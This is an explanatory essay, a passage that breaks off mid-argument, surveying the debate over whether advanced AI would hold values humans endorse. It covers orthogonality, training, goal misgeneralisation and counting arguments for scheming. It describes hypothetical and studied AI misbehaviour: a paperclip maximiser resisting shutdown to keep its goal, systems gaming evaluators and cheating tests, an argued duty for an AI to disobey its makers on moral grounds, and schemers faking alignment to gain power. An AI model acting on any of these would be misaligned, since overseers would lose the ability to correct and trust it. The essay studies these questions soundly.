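# Would advanced AI systems come to hold values that humans regard as valuable?

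## What exactly is in dispute?

Researchers and philosophers disagree about what very capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems would want, and about whether a future controlled by such systems would be worth having by human standards. Some expect the systems to pursue more or less arbitrary aims, leading to an empty or hostile future. Others expect them to acquire human values, or something close to them. Some writers think law and trade would protect people whatever the systems wanted, and others think a civilisation of AIs could be good in its own right. For years, they had no working systems to use as evidence. As of late 2026, companies sell AI systems that write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Researchers can study how these systems behave, and developers have to decide what conduct to encourage each time they train a new one.

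### Goals, alignment and succession

In this debate, an AI system "wants" an outcome if it picks its actions because they lead to that outcome, and picks other actions when something blocks the first ones. A system can want something in this sense without having feelings. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) warns against reading human motives into machines, using the example of people who say that their car didn't want to start.

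A final goal is something an agent (a person or machine that acts to bring things about) wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to reach a final goal. Someone who spends the evening listening to music they love is usually pursuing a final goal. Filing a tax return is almost always an instrumental goal; as Bostrom observes, people do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they care about. The same goal can be both final and instrumental. Most humans want to stay alive for its own sake and also because they must be alive to finish their projects, while an artificial agent might have only the second reason.

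An aligned AI is one that tries to do what the people it works for want. This definition follows the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who explained it in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. An aligned AI can still make mistakes, just as an assistant who mishears and books the wrong train is still trying to do what the boss wants.

An unaligned AI pursues aims that the people it serves did not intend, whether those aims are good or bad. A bookkeeper who skims money for himself is unaligned with his employer, and so is one who secretly sends the firm's profits to famine relief. A getaway driver may be perfectly aligned with a bank robber. Alignment is a relation between a system and whoever it serves, so knowing whether a system is aligned does not by itself tell us whether the results will be good. Treating every unaligned AI as bad by definition would settle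 a large part of the dispute without argument.

A successor is an AI system or AI civilisation that takes over the main control of the future from humans. A company founder who hires a brilliant manager and lets her make nearly all the decisions has no successor yet, because he can still dismiss her. She becomes his successor once he hands her the voting shares. The handover to AI could be sudden or gradual, and humans could agree to it, resist it or fail to notice it.

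Endorsement on reflection is approval that people would still give after learning the facts and thinking the matter through. For example, a mother is dismayed when her daughter gives up law for carpentry. After visiting the workshop and seeing what the work involves and how her daughter lives, she comes to think it a good life, though she would never want it for herself. She endorses her daughter's values without sharing them. Reflection can also take approval away, as when a buyer loves a house until he reads the surveyor's report. The standard is hard to apply because nobody can complete the process, and two careful people might reach different conclusions.

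### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's examples of arbitrary final goals include counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi for ever, and maximising the number of paperclips in the agent's future light cone, the region of space and time that its actions could ever affect. The paperclip maximiser has become the stock example.

Suppose that a paperclip maximiser starts out in charge of a factory. It needs steel and the money to buy it. It will try to keep running, because it can't make paperclips once someone has switched it off. It will also try to preserve its goal, because a later version with the goal of making staples would make fewer paperclips. It may study metallurgy, sign contracts and answer letters politely. For a long time, an observer might mistake it for an unusually ambitious manufacturer, because the observer would see only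 its pursuit of instrumental goals, many of which a business shares.

The difference appears when the instrumental reasons no longer apply. A human manufacturer who has grown rich will at some point spend the money on his children or a boat. The maximiser values nothing but paperclips, so it makes more of them. It has no malice towards humans, but they matter to it only as customers, obstacles or raw material, and once it is powerful enough to do without customers, it has no reason to look after them. Given its goal, the maximiser makes no error of reasoning at any step.

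The example stands for any goal whose results would strike people as pointless if they filled the universe. Whether real systems are likely to end up with such goals is a separate question. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that an AI with a simple goal like this would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That was before developers trained large systems on enormous quantities of human writing, and his claim is now one of the points on which the two sides differ most.

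### How the debate began

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts, mainly about how fast AI might improve. The posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it would leave everyone else behind (the "foom" of the title), and Hanson thought this unlikely.

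Values came up repeatedly in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, who did not always use words in the same way. In a post of 16 November 2008, Hanson wrote as though an innovation were "unfriendly" when it let one competitor severely dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that he used the word to describe final goals and behaviour, and that a mind far more powerful than any other could be quite friendly if it didn't go around killing people or telling them what to do. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. How much power an AI system would have is a separate question from what it would do with that power, but even Hanson and Yudkowsky had confused the two.

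A month later Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power, including the power to fix an AI's goals exactly. He ruled out the answer that any intelligence pursues its own interests, so the AI would just be a trading partner for humanity. He argued that if builders can choose an AI's goals and they make a self-interested trader, they have chosen to do so and should defend the choice. Hanson replied that he would take advice and think very carefully before doing anything. He approved of Yudkowsky's working on such plans but objected that they drew attention away from scenarios he considered more likely. On this point, at least, they disagreed less about what would be good than about whether any one system would ever be in a position to decide.

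Yudkowsky and Hanson then each wrote a short statement of his view of values that people still return to. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claimed that a future without a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morality will hold "almost nothing of worth". Hanson wrote *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) after a workshop where about two dozen experts had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thought that they had missed the big picture, and that a law acceptable to both humans and robots matters more.

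Bostrom's 2012 paper gave the discussion much of its vocabulary. It contains the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. In 2018 Christiano asked which unaligned AIs, if any, would make good successors. He thought it was too hasty to assume that none would, as his colleagues often did, or to welcome whatever came along, as other people seemed happy to do.

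### Three questions that people run together

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating the following as one question.

1. Will AI systems share human values?
2. If they don't, will they have other values that humans would endorse on reflection?
3. Could the outcome be good for humans whatever the AI systems want?

Sharing a desire can cause conflict, as when two brothers fight because both want the last slice of cake. An AI system that wanted wealth, safety and standing for itself would have very human motives, but they would not reassure anyone. People who hope for shared values usually mean that AI systems would care about the same things humans care about, including human lives going well. They still have to specify which humans they mean, since people disagree about a great deal.

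Humans can endorse values that differ from their own. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky welcomes the thought of a galactic civilisation of strange beings who pursue pleasures he cannot begin to empathise with, and says this is what the future looks like if things go right. He argues that such a future will not come about by itself, because the taste for strangeness and variety is a human value, and a successor without that taste would have no reason to produce them. Someone who is willing to let AIs be different therefore disagrees with him only if they also think the difference would probably be a good one.

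People also disagree about how demanding the test should be. Hanson's standard is looser than Yudkowsky's. In a remark that the online essay *Value Deathism* criticizes, he calls it "ok (if not ideal)" for later generations to end up with different values, and points out that people today have already moved away from their ancestors' values. Moral theory matters too. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett considers the question partly from the standpoint of total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. If well-being is pleasure, as one version of this view holds, conscious AIs would count morally just as conscious humans do. A reader who thinks humanity's survival matters in addition to that sum could accept all of Barnett's predictions and still regret the outcome.

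A third question is what would happen to humans, and the answers to the other two don't settle it. People might live comfortably among AI systems with baffling aims if those systems respected property and kept their contracts. But if an AI civilisation displaced every human, the outcome for humans would be terrible even if that civilisation were full of friendship and discovery and its values passed any test of reflection.

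Whether an outcome seems good can depend on how much of the universe one cares about. When Christiano asked about good successors, he was thinking mainly about what they would do with all the other stars and galaxies, and he set aside what happens on Earth. If Earth prospered but the rest of the universe were turned into paperclips, two people could agree on every fact about that world and still disagree about whether things had gone well. Someone who worries only about people would think the result was splendid, while someone who cares about everything the universe could have contained would consider it a nearly total loss.

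### Four routes to a good outcome, and the view that denies them

Optimists do not all rely on the same mechanism. The hopes on offer come down to four:

1. Reasoning leads any sufficiently clever mind to good values, much as it leads any competent mathematician to the same theorems.
2. Training passes human values on to AI systems, which learn from human writing and human feedback.
3. Competition selects for decent values, because agents that cooperate and keep their word do better than agents that don't.
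4. Law and trade protect humans regardless of what AI systems want.

These would lead to different outcomes. If training works as hoped, AI systems would share human values. Reasoning and competition might give them values that differ from ours but that we would still endorse. Law and trade would ensure only that humans do well, and only under certain conditions. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson notes that people have long used contracts and treaties to live at peace with strangers whose values they need not like, as long as the strangers are similar enough to use the same methods.

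The opposing view rejects all four hopes. On this view, greater intelligence makes an agent better at getting what it already wants but doesn't change what it wants. Training produces at best a rough copy of human values, which is not good enough. Competition rewards whatever succeeds, whether or not it is decent, and law restrains only those who have something to fear from breaking it. Yudkowsky attributes the first and third hopes to imaginary objectors, who insist that no superintelligence could be so mistaken as to repeat a single experience forever, or that any mind content with such repetition would die out. He rejects both objections and holds that wonderful things come about only where an agent that values them works to create them.

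This kind of pessimist needs all four routes to fail, while an optimist may need only one to succeed, depending on what he hopes for. Someone who gives each route modest odds could therefore still be fairly hopeful, provided the routes fail independently of one another. The argument of 2008 gives a reason to doubt that they would. If one system became powerful enough to ignore everybody else, competition and law would stop restraining it at the same time. The outcome would then depend on what that system wanted, and only reasoning and training would be left as grounds for expecting it to want anything good.

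## Does greater intelligence bring better goals?

Socrates held that virtue is a kind of knowledge and that nobody knowingly does wrong. If he was right, people building a powerful AI system could concentrate on making it intelligent, and good conduct would follow. The hope that reasoning leads to good values rests on some version of this idea, which the orthogonality thesis contradicts.

Bostrom writes that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He pictures a graph with these two axes, where each point stands for an agent that could exist. The graph includes a brilliant paperclip maximiser, a dim-witted one, and a brilliant machine whose only goal is human happiness.

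Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is finding steps that lead to a given result. He avoids the word "rationality" because many philosophers use it to mean more than this. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man could still be intelligent, since he could be very skilled at scheduling his dental work for Tuesdays.

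Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at planning, because that skill is what lets a machine change the world, whether or not the machine is wise. Someone who uses the word to include knowing what is worth wanting is therefore talking about something else and doesn't contradict him.

His main argument is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal, much as a satnav can find the quickest way to a hospital or to a bank that the driver plans to rob. The words "more or less" in his full statement of the thesis allow for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

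### Armstrong's three steps

Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong tried to defend the thesis more fully in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He concedes that it is false if taken literally, and he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that writing them down would take five planets' worth of material. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

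He starts with agents that could exist in theory, and his main example is AIXI, a mathematical recipe for an ideal learner and planner. AIXI receives observations and a numerical reward. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight, with each extra binary digit halving the weight. After a thousand sunrises, for example, a program that predicts a sunrise every day gets more weight than one that predicts a sunrise every day until next Thursday, because the second program is longer. AIXI then chooses the course of action with the highest weighted average reward across all these programs.

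AIXI would pursue any reward equally well, whether it tracked paperclips or cured patients. No computer could finish AIXI's calculation, and the workable approximations need absurd amounts of computing power. Armstrong therefore asks us to imagine a being with AIXI's unlimited resources that tries to design an ordinary machine to make paperclips in our world. If it could succeed, such a machine is possible, even if the being that designed it is not. Anyone who denies that such a machine is possible must hold that no efficient machine could pursue certain goals, and that a rich society desperate to build one would still fail after a million years of trying.

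Armstrong next considers AI systems about as clever as humans. Humans have had an enormous range of goals, and his examples include religious saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. If we can build a human-level AI at all, he thinks we can probably build one with any goal that some human has had. To extend the argument to other goals, he imagines a man held at gunpoint. The man will walk dogs or solve equations as instructed, with his intelligence intact, though all he wants is not to be shot. A single program could contain both gunman and victim, with a simple part that measures progress towards some goal and punishes the clever part when progress is slow. The program as a whole would then pursue whatever the simple part measures. This design seems sound as long as the clever part submits to the threat, but a clever enough part would look for a way to take control of the punishment.

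Armstrong accepts that the orthogonality thesis looks most vulnerable for superhuman systems, because every route to such a system might lead to the same few goals, whatever its makers intended. He replies that the makers would try to prevent this. A tyrant who wanted an AI that served only him, and suspected that very clever AIs tend to become kind, would do everything he could to keep his own from becoming kind. Convergence on good values would require all such attempts to fail, even when the makers knew what to expect.

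Armstrong also imagines an oracle, a machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of possible actions. A person of ordinary intelligence who cared only about paperclips could ask the oracle which plan would produce the most paperclips, and then carry it out. Together they would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. This is probably his best argument, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and that ability is most of what an oracle needs. A believer in convergence would have to say that a mind able to answer such questions would start to care how its answers were used, and would refuse to help.

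### Possible minds and likely minds

For machines that people could really build, Armstrong claims only that high intelligence puts very little constraint on an agent's final goals, not that he has proved the thesis. Bostrom explains in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal, whether an arbitrary one or respect for humans.

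According to the orthogonality thesis, highly intelligent minds could have terrible goals or wonderful ones. It doesn't establish how common either would be. So if the thesis is true, we can't infer that an AI system will be good from the fact that it is intelligent, but we also can't infer that it will probably be bad. To judge that, we would need to know how AI systems come by their goals, which depends largely on how people train them. Armstrong, who defends the thesis, expects designers to aim at a narrow range of goals, and says the thesis matters to them mainly as a warning.

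To refute the thesis, critics must show that intelligent minds with bad goals are impossible, but showing that such minds are unlikely would be enough to reassure us. Most of the objections below are weak arguments that such minds are impossible, though some are rather better arguments that they are unlikely.

### Would moral truth move a clever mind?

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging something to be right brings some motivation to do it. Together they seem to conflict with Bostrom's view, because a mind far more intelligent than ours would presumably discover any moral truths that exist, and would then want to act on them.

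In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung attributes this argument to the mathematician Olle Häggström and notes that both views have serious support. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true) accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. The figures don't show how many held both views, and Dung thinks that being a realist makes a philosopher more likely to reject internalism.

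Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it doesn't predict how intelligent minds will behave. A professor might write superb papers on the duty to help strangers and give his friends wise advice, yet never feel the slightest inclination to help anyone. Internalists usually admit that such a man could exist, but they say that his "I ought to help" isn't a sincere moral judgement, because no motive comes with it. Perhaps he is merely reporting what other people call right. A machine might likewise declare that killing is wrong and then turn everybody into paperclips. The internalist would say that it never truly judged killing to be wrong, which Dung writes "is not comforting".

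A defender of the argument could reply that the professor doesn't fully understand what "wrong" means, and that a mind that surpassed us in every respect would. But Bostrom had already allowed for this. Even if moral facts move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them and still plan superbly. We could refuse to call that machine superintelligent, but it would be just as dangerous. The argument works only if the gap in moral understanding would also impair its planning, and internalism gives no reason to think that it would.

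A sincere moral motive can also be weak. A man who believes that eating meat is wrong may feel a twinge of guilt and still order the steak. David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. That would support Bostrom's position, but Bostrom points out that he doesn't need Hume to be right, because an agent need only be able to have other desires strong enough to outweigh the moral one.

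Dung's reply defeats the argument from internalism, but it doesn't address the claim that understanding something like agony tends to cause a mind to want to stop it. That is a psychological claim, and only evidence about real minds could support it.

### Being good at ethics

The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, offers evidence of roughly this kind. He points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, a system that developed great general intelligence would normally develop moral sensitivity too, and engineers could not easily remove one without damaging the other. Parents and teachers rely on a similar idea when they hope that history and novels will make children kinder as well as better informed, and their hope isn't obviously foolish.

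Dung answers that skill at moral reasoning is different from having moral goals. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what one ought to do and still have no interest in doing it. Similarly, a con man who understands what his victims trust and fear is better at robbing them.

A paperclip maximiser could ask whether paperclips are worth making, but it would judge this by how many paperclips would result, so it would keep its goal. In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) imagines a pill that would make people stop caring about babies, and perhaps start to enjoy killing them. Decent people would refuse it, even for a reward. She takes this to show that an AI that really shared our values might choose to keep them. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximiser would refuse a change that made it care about babies.

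Humans do revise their final goals, however, so Dung has to explain why a machine might not. He suggests that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is hard to believe, because a monk who loses his faith and leaves the monastery has changed more than how he satisfies those drives. Dung also suggests that humans and AI systems may differ in this respect, which is possible but needs an explanation. One explanation is that people care about many things and, when they reflect, weigh some against others. The monk, for example, cared about truth as well as God. A mind with a single goal would have no other goal to weigh against it.

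Education may work in a similar way. When a girl who loves animals reads a book about how farmed pigs live and gives up bacon, the book changes what she does because she already cares about animals. Humans also start with most of their motives in common. Bostrom remarks that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours in the space of all possible minds. So even if education reliably improves people, it may not improve a machine that starts with no concern for anyone.

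Armstrong tries to settle the matter by listing scientists. Darwin was humane, Newton was vindictive, and Shirō Ishii, whom Armstrong classes as evil, ran germ warfare experiments on prisoners. These examples show that brilliance doesn't guarantee decency, but Railton's claim is about what usually happens, and a list can't establish whether brilliant people are decent more often than others. Dung accepts that Railton's claim is, strictly speaking, consistent with the orthogonality thesis, but it would still be very good news if it were true of machines.

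### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis in Bostrom's narrow sense but object to how people use it to argue that AI could wipe out humanity. As they reconstruct it, the usual argument has two premises: AI may become superintelligent and escape our control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In the first premise, they say, "intelligence" means more of what humans have, including the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. In the second, it means skill at reaching a goal that someone else has supplied. Because the word changes meaning between the premises, the argument does not establish its conclusion.

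They then try using the same meaning of "intelligence" in both premises, and find a problem with each option. If it means general intelligence, it is unclear why a mind that can reflect on everything else couldn't reflect on its goals. If it means narrow intelligence, the machine may not be dangerous. A chess program takes nothing beyond the board into account, whereas an adult playing against a small child may see that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

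Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. In frightening stories about AI, it can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances of winning. Yet it apparently can't think that stabbing people hurts them and should be avoided, or that some things matter more than Go. They think any line between the thoughts it can and can't have is arbitrary.

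But people who fear AlphaGo+++ don't have to draw this line. The program may have every one of these thoughts. It would surely know that stabbing hurts, if only because it would have to predict how people react to knives. It might also understand what humans mean when they say that some things matter more than Go, but it wouldn't care about those things. As Dung says, a superintelligence may be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it. Müller and Cannon do discuss the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation, but they then ask whether an AI with no motivation at all would be dangerous. AlphaGo+++ does have a motivation, which is to win at Go. One meaning of "intelligence" is therefore enough: the ability to think about anything, used to pursue what the agent already wants.

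The two philosophers are right that AIXI and similar models do not let an agent revise its goals. A real system might have several loosely held aims, as people do, and reflection might change them. Bostrom allows that an agent could have the goal of becoming compassionate, and would then willingly rewrite its other goals. Greater intelligence would make such an agent both more capable and morally better, but its wish to improve would have to come from something other than intelligence.

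### Can knowledge and values come apart?

Dung says that to undermine the thesis, someone would have to show that a mind can't have or learn certain abilities unless it has particular final goals. He leaves open whether anyone could show this. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) attempts something close to it in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*.

Heylighen argues that prediction and valuation evolved together because both keep an animal alive. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is both predicting that it may be poisonous and judging it to be bad. Values also direct the animal's attention. Without them, he argues, any mind would face the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might turn out to matter. A chess player has about 30 possible moves per turn over about 60 turns, which makes about 30⁶⁰ possible games, or 4 × 10⁸⁸. No computer could go through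 them all, and ordinary life has far more possibilities than chess. A machine that judged every option only by how many paperclips it would produce could therefore never finish evaluating them.

Heylighen thinks large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, avoid this problem because they learn from human writing. They build an answer by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, and which text is likely depends on what human authors know and what they consider sensible and decent. He says there is zero chance that such a model, if asked to design a paperclip factory, will propose human flesh as a raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these systems.

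Heylighen's argument may show that a general intelligence needs values of some sort, but it doesn't show that those values must be good. A mind needs some way of telling what is worth its attention, but this need not have anything to do with kindness. Go programs beat the best human players without examining every possible game, and they have no morals. A wolf's senses also reflect values, which help it hunt sheep. Heylighen himself writes that natural selection promotes selfishness.

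Heylighen's account of language models also contains a tension. He holds that they have no goals of their own and take them from whatever the user types. A system that will work towards almost any aim a stranger gives it looks much like an example of Bostrom's thesis. Heylighen accepts that developers must add safeguards against criminals and against harmful steps towards innocent goals, such as blackmail, and that users can sometimes get round these safeguards. If knowledge and decency did go together, the safeguards would be much less necessary.

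Systems that learn from human writing probably pick up human values as they pick up human knowledge, at least to some extent. This gives some grounds for hope about AI built this way. But that hope depends on the training, so it gives no reason to expect the same of an intelligent system that learned from something else.

### What people expect of a clever machine

Newer and more capable models tend to agree more closely with human moral judgements. The psychologists Simon Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), attribute this mainly to developers' safety work. They say an equally capable model without such training doesn't agree as closely. They asked whether ordinary people also credit safety work, or think that intelligence itself makes a machine good.

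They ran nine preregistered studies with about 3,900 participants in all. In the five main studies, British adults read about either a man called Tom or an AI system called OmegaAI. In one study, 695 people read that experts had found Tom or OmegaAI to be extremely high, or very low, in intelligence or in morality, and then rated Tom or OmegaAI on scales from 1 to 7. Those who read about high intelligence also expected more morality. In another study, 739 people read about a scientific breakthrough that drastically raised Tom's or OmegaAI's very low intelligence or morality. Morality ratings rose after the boost to intelligence, and more so for the AI than for the man.

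"Moral" might simply have meant "knows a lot about morality" to these participants, which would be a reasonable thing to infer from intelligence. So Myers and Everett refined the questions. They told people to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has, which is close to Bostrom's definition. They also asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding moral norms, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. In a study of 362 people, the boost to intelligence raised ratings of the AI's moral motivation by 1.07 standard deviations, against 0.56 for Tom. (A standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large.)

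The last study makes it less likely that the questions themselves created the link by forcing people with no opinion to choose an answer. It asked 365 people how much the boost would change each trait, using a slider they could leave at the midpoint to indicate no change. On average, they placed moral motivation well above the midpoint for both the AI and Tom, and they expected an even larger rise in moral competence. They also thought the smarter AI would be both more trustworthy and more dangerous, so they weren't simply rating it favorably on everything.

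The participants judged short written descriptions, and people elsewhere might answer differently. The studies also don't show whether the participants were wrong. Myers and Everett suggest that the public may be roughly right about current systems, but for the wrong reason. People who think that intelligence produces good behaviour may see little need to pay for the safety work, and if companies then did less of it, the belief would no longer be even roughly right.

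### If there are moral truths to find

Sekatskaya thinks that if moral realism is true and moral truths are like mathematical ones, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI systems will come to agree about morality. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who all prove the same theorem will agree about it, however different they are in other ways. She doesn't call moral agreement certain, because nobody knows which moral claims are true or how a mind would discover them.

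She also stresses that recognising a duty doesn't force anyone to perform it. Unlike the law of gravity, a promise can be broken. Yet she says that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will follow the true moral values whatever its designers want. This is puzzling, because by her own account the AI would be free not to follow them. Her conclusion needs the further assumption that the AI cares about doing right, which Bostrom and Dung say we can't take for granted. An AI that knew the moral truth without caring about it might still be useful, since people could ask it for advice, but they would have to hope that it had some other reason to answer honestly.

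If the AI did care, it might act in ways its makers dislike. Sekatskaya argues that an AI which found a conflict between its orders and the true moral values would have a duty to disobey. It would be right to do so, even though it would then be unaligned with the people it worked for. For example, it might conclude that farming animals for food is a great wrong and refuse to help run the farms. Many people would be furious, though some might come to agree after thinking it through. Sekatskaya also expects a clash over the AI's own status, because a system that understood itself as a moral agent would reject any values that treated it as a mere tool.

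Moral realism offers hope that AI systems would do what is right, but what is right might not be good for us. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't wish to defend this view, and they add that extinction might not involve harming anyone. Dung remarks that if our extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist an AI that brought it about.

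The comparison with mathematics also fails when people need to check an AI system's conclusions. When a computer produces a surprising proof, mathematicians can check it line by line, and they mostly agree on what counts as a mistake. Moral philosophers have no such procedure, so if an AI system refused an order and said that it had discovered a moral truth, its makers might have no reliable way to tell whether it had found something they had missed or had made a mistake.

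## Would training pass human values on to AI systems?

If intelligence doesn't supply an AI system's values, they must come from the way people build it. Engineers don't write a large language model's aims into its code. They arrange billions of numbers, called weights, into a repetitive mathematical structure, and a fairly simple procedure then adjusts the weights for months. Jakub Kraus describes this process in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) and adds that nobody can look at 500 billion weights and tell what behaviour they will produce.

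Training uses gradient descent, which measures how badly the system did on some examples, calculates which tiny change to each weight would have improved the result, makes those changes, and repeats the process with more examples. The definition of improvement differs between stages of training, and so does the way the system might acquire human values.

### From predicting text to doing tasks

Training starts by giving the system trillions of words, mostly of human writing, and having it predict each next piece of text from what came before. After "She lied to her sister about the money, and all week she felt", for example, "guilty" is a better guess than "purple". To keep making good guesses of this kind, a system has to learn a good deal about lying, family and guilt. But this stage rewards only accuracy, so a system gets as much credit for predicting a torturer's next words as a nurse's.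 *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on a blog run by the AI company Anthropic, says that the system learns to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

That later training usually begins with people writing good answers, or comparing two answers and picking the better one, and the procedure makes answers like these more likely. The developer's values influence the training through the instructions to the raters, and the raters' weaknesses influence it too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

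Developers then train the system on tasks using reinforcement learning. For example, the system tries to repair a computer program, and an automatic test checks the result. Training strengthens whatever behavior led to a pass, including cheating. The reward at this stage may have nothing to do with human values.

An AI system can learn the wrong goal even if its reward is never wrong during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference from its score until the coin moved. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation.

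Whether human values carry over depends partly on the mix of training stages. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* argues that a system trained purely to imitate humans would very likely not take total control and let humanity die out, because no human has gained such control and very few would accept extinction if they had it. This argument applies less the more developers rely on reinforcement learning, which trains systems to succeed at tasks rather than only to imitate humans.

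### Squirrels, sucralose and red barns

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what a system will want once it is far more capable. In the book's online supplement, they imagine an AI that has learned to paint your barn red. It might like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from you. Most likely it has a mixture of such preferences, any of which would lead it to paint the barn.

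Their main evidence is evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, yet few people care about passing on their genes as such. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the supplement, starts with squirrels, which hoard nuts without any plan to survive the winter and breed in spring. Mutation could produce a blind urge to bury nuts much sooner than the sophisticated brain needed for such a plan, and the squirrels that had the urge survived more winters.

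Our taste for sugar evolved in a similar way. Evolution was more likely to produce genes that made sweet food pleasant than genes that gave us the concept of nutrition and a desire for it. The difference hardly mattered to our ancestors, because sweet food was usually nourishing. Then people invented sucralose, which they buy because it tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. Contraception likewise lets people have sex without reproducing. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that new video games draw longer queues than sperm banks do, even though sperm banks offer men the chance to have hundreds of children.

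They also ran an online poll about a hypothetical offer, though they caution against taking the results too seriously. For one dollar, a "shady superbeing" would put one of your chromosomes into each of a million children born next year. People have 46 chromosomes, so this is genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children. Nearly half of the more than 1,500 respondents refused.

They conclude that training finds drives that coincide with the intended result in the training setting, and that intelligence and technology then create ways to satisfy those drives without producing that result. A chatbot may obey us now, but they expect that with enough power it would invent "its own sucralose version of subservience", which would satisfy its drives better than obeying anyone. Hanson objects in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that the same argument would be a reason to condemn any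 descendants who changed, not only AIs.

### Does gradient descent resemble evolution?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that natural selection could alter only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every weight in the network that produces the behaviour. They think it resembles learning within one lifetime, which they consider fairly predictable. For example, a child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

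In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points to another difference between evolution and AI training. Evolution couldn't have aimed human desires directly at genetic fitness, because until recently no human had the concept. A language model acquires concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers start to shape its conduct, so training can build its motives around them. Kraus observes that evolution also had no engineers to stop the process, test the animals and change the conditions.

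These differences seem to me to weaken the analogy a good deal.

But they don't eliminate it, because gradient descent trained the coin-collecting agent directly, with no genome in between, and the agent still learned the wrong aim. When two aims produce the same behaviour throughout training, adjusting every weight doesn't determine which one the agent learns. That depends on something else, such as which aim is easier to learn.

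The lending example also relies on more than training. The child already wants to belong and feels shame when neighbours disapprove. A language model may have picked up something that serves the same function, but the example doesn't show that it has.

### Counting goals

The barn example suggests an argument that the system will probably end up with a goal its developers didn't intend, because far more goals fit the training data than the intended one. Carlsmith gave a careful version of this argument in an earlier report on scheming, which means pretending to be aligned to gain power later. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well while people are watching. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer therefore score well, so other things being equal,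 we should expect training to produce a schemer.

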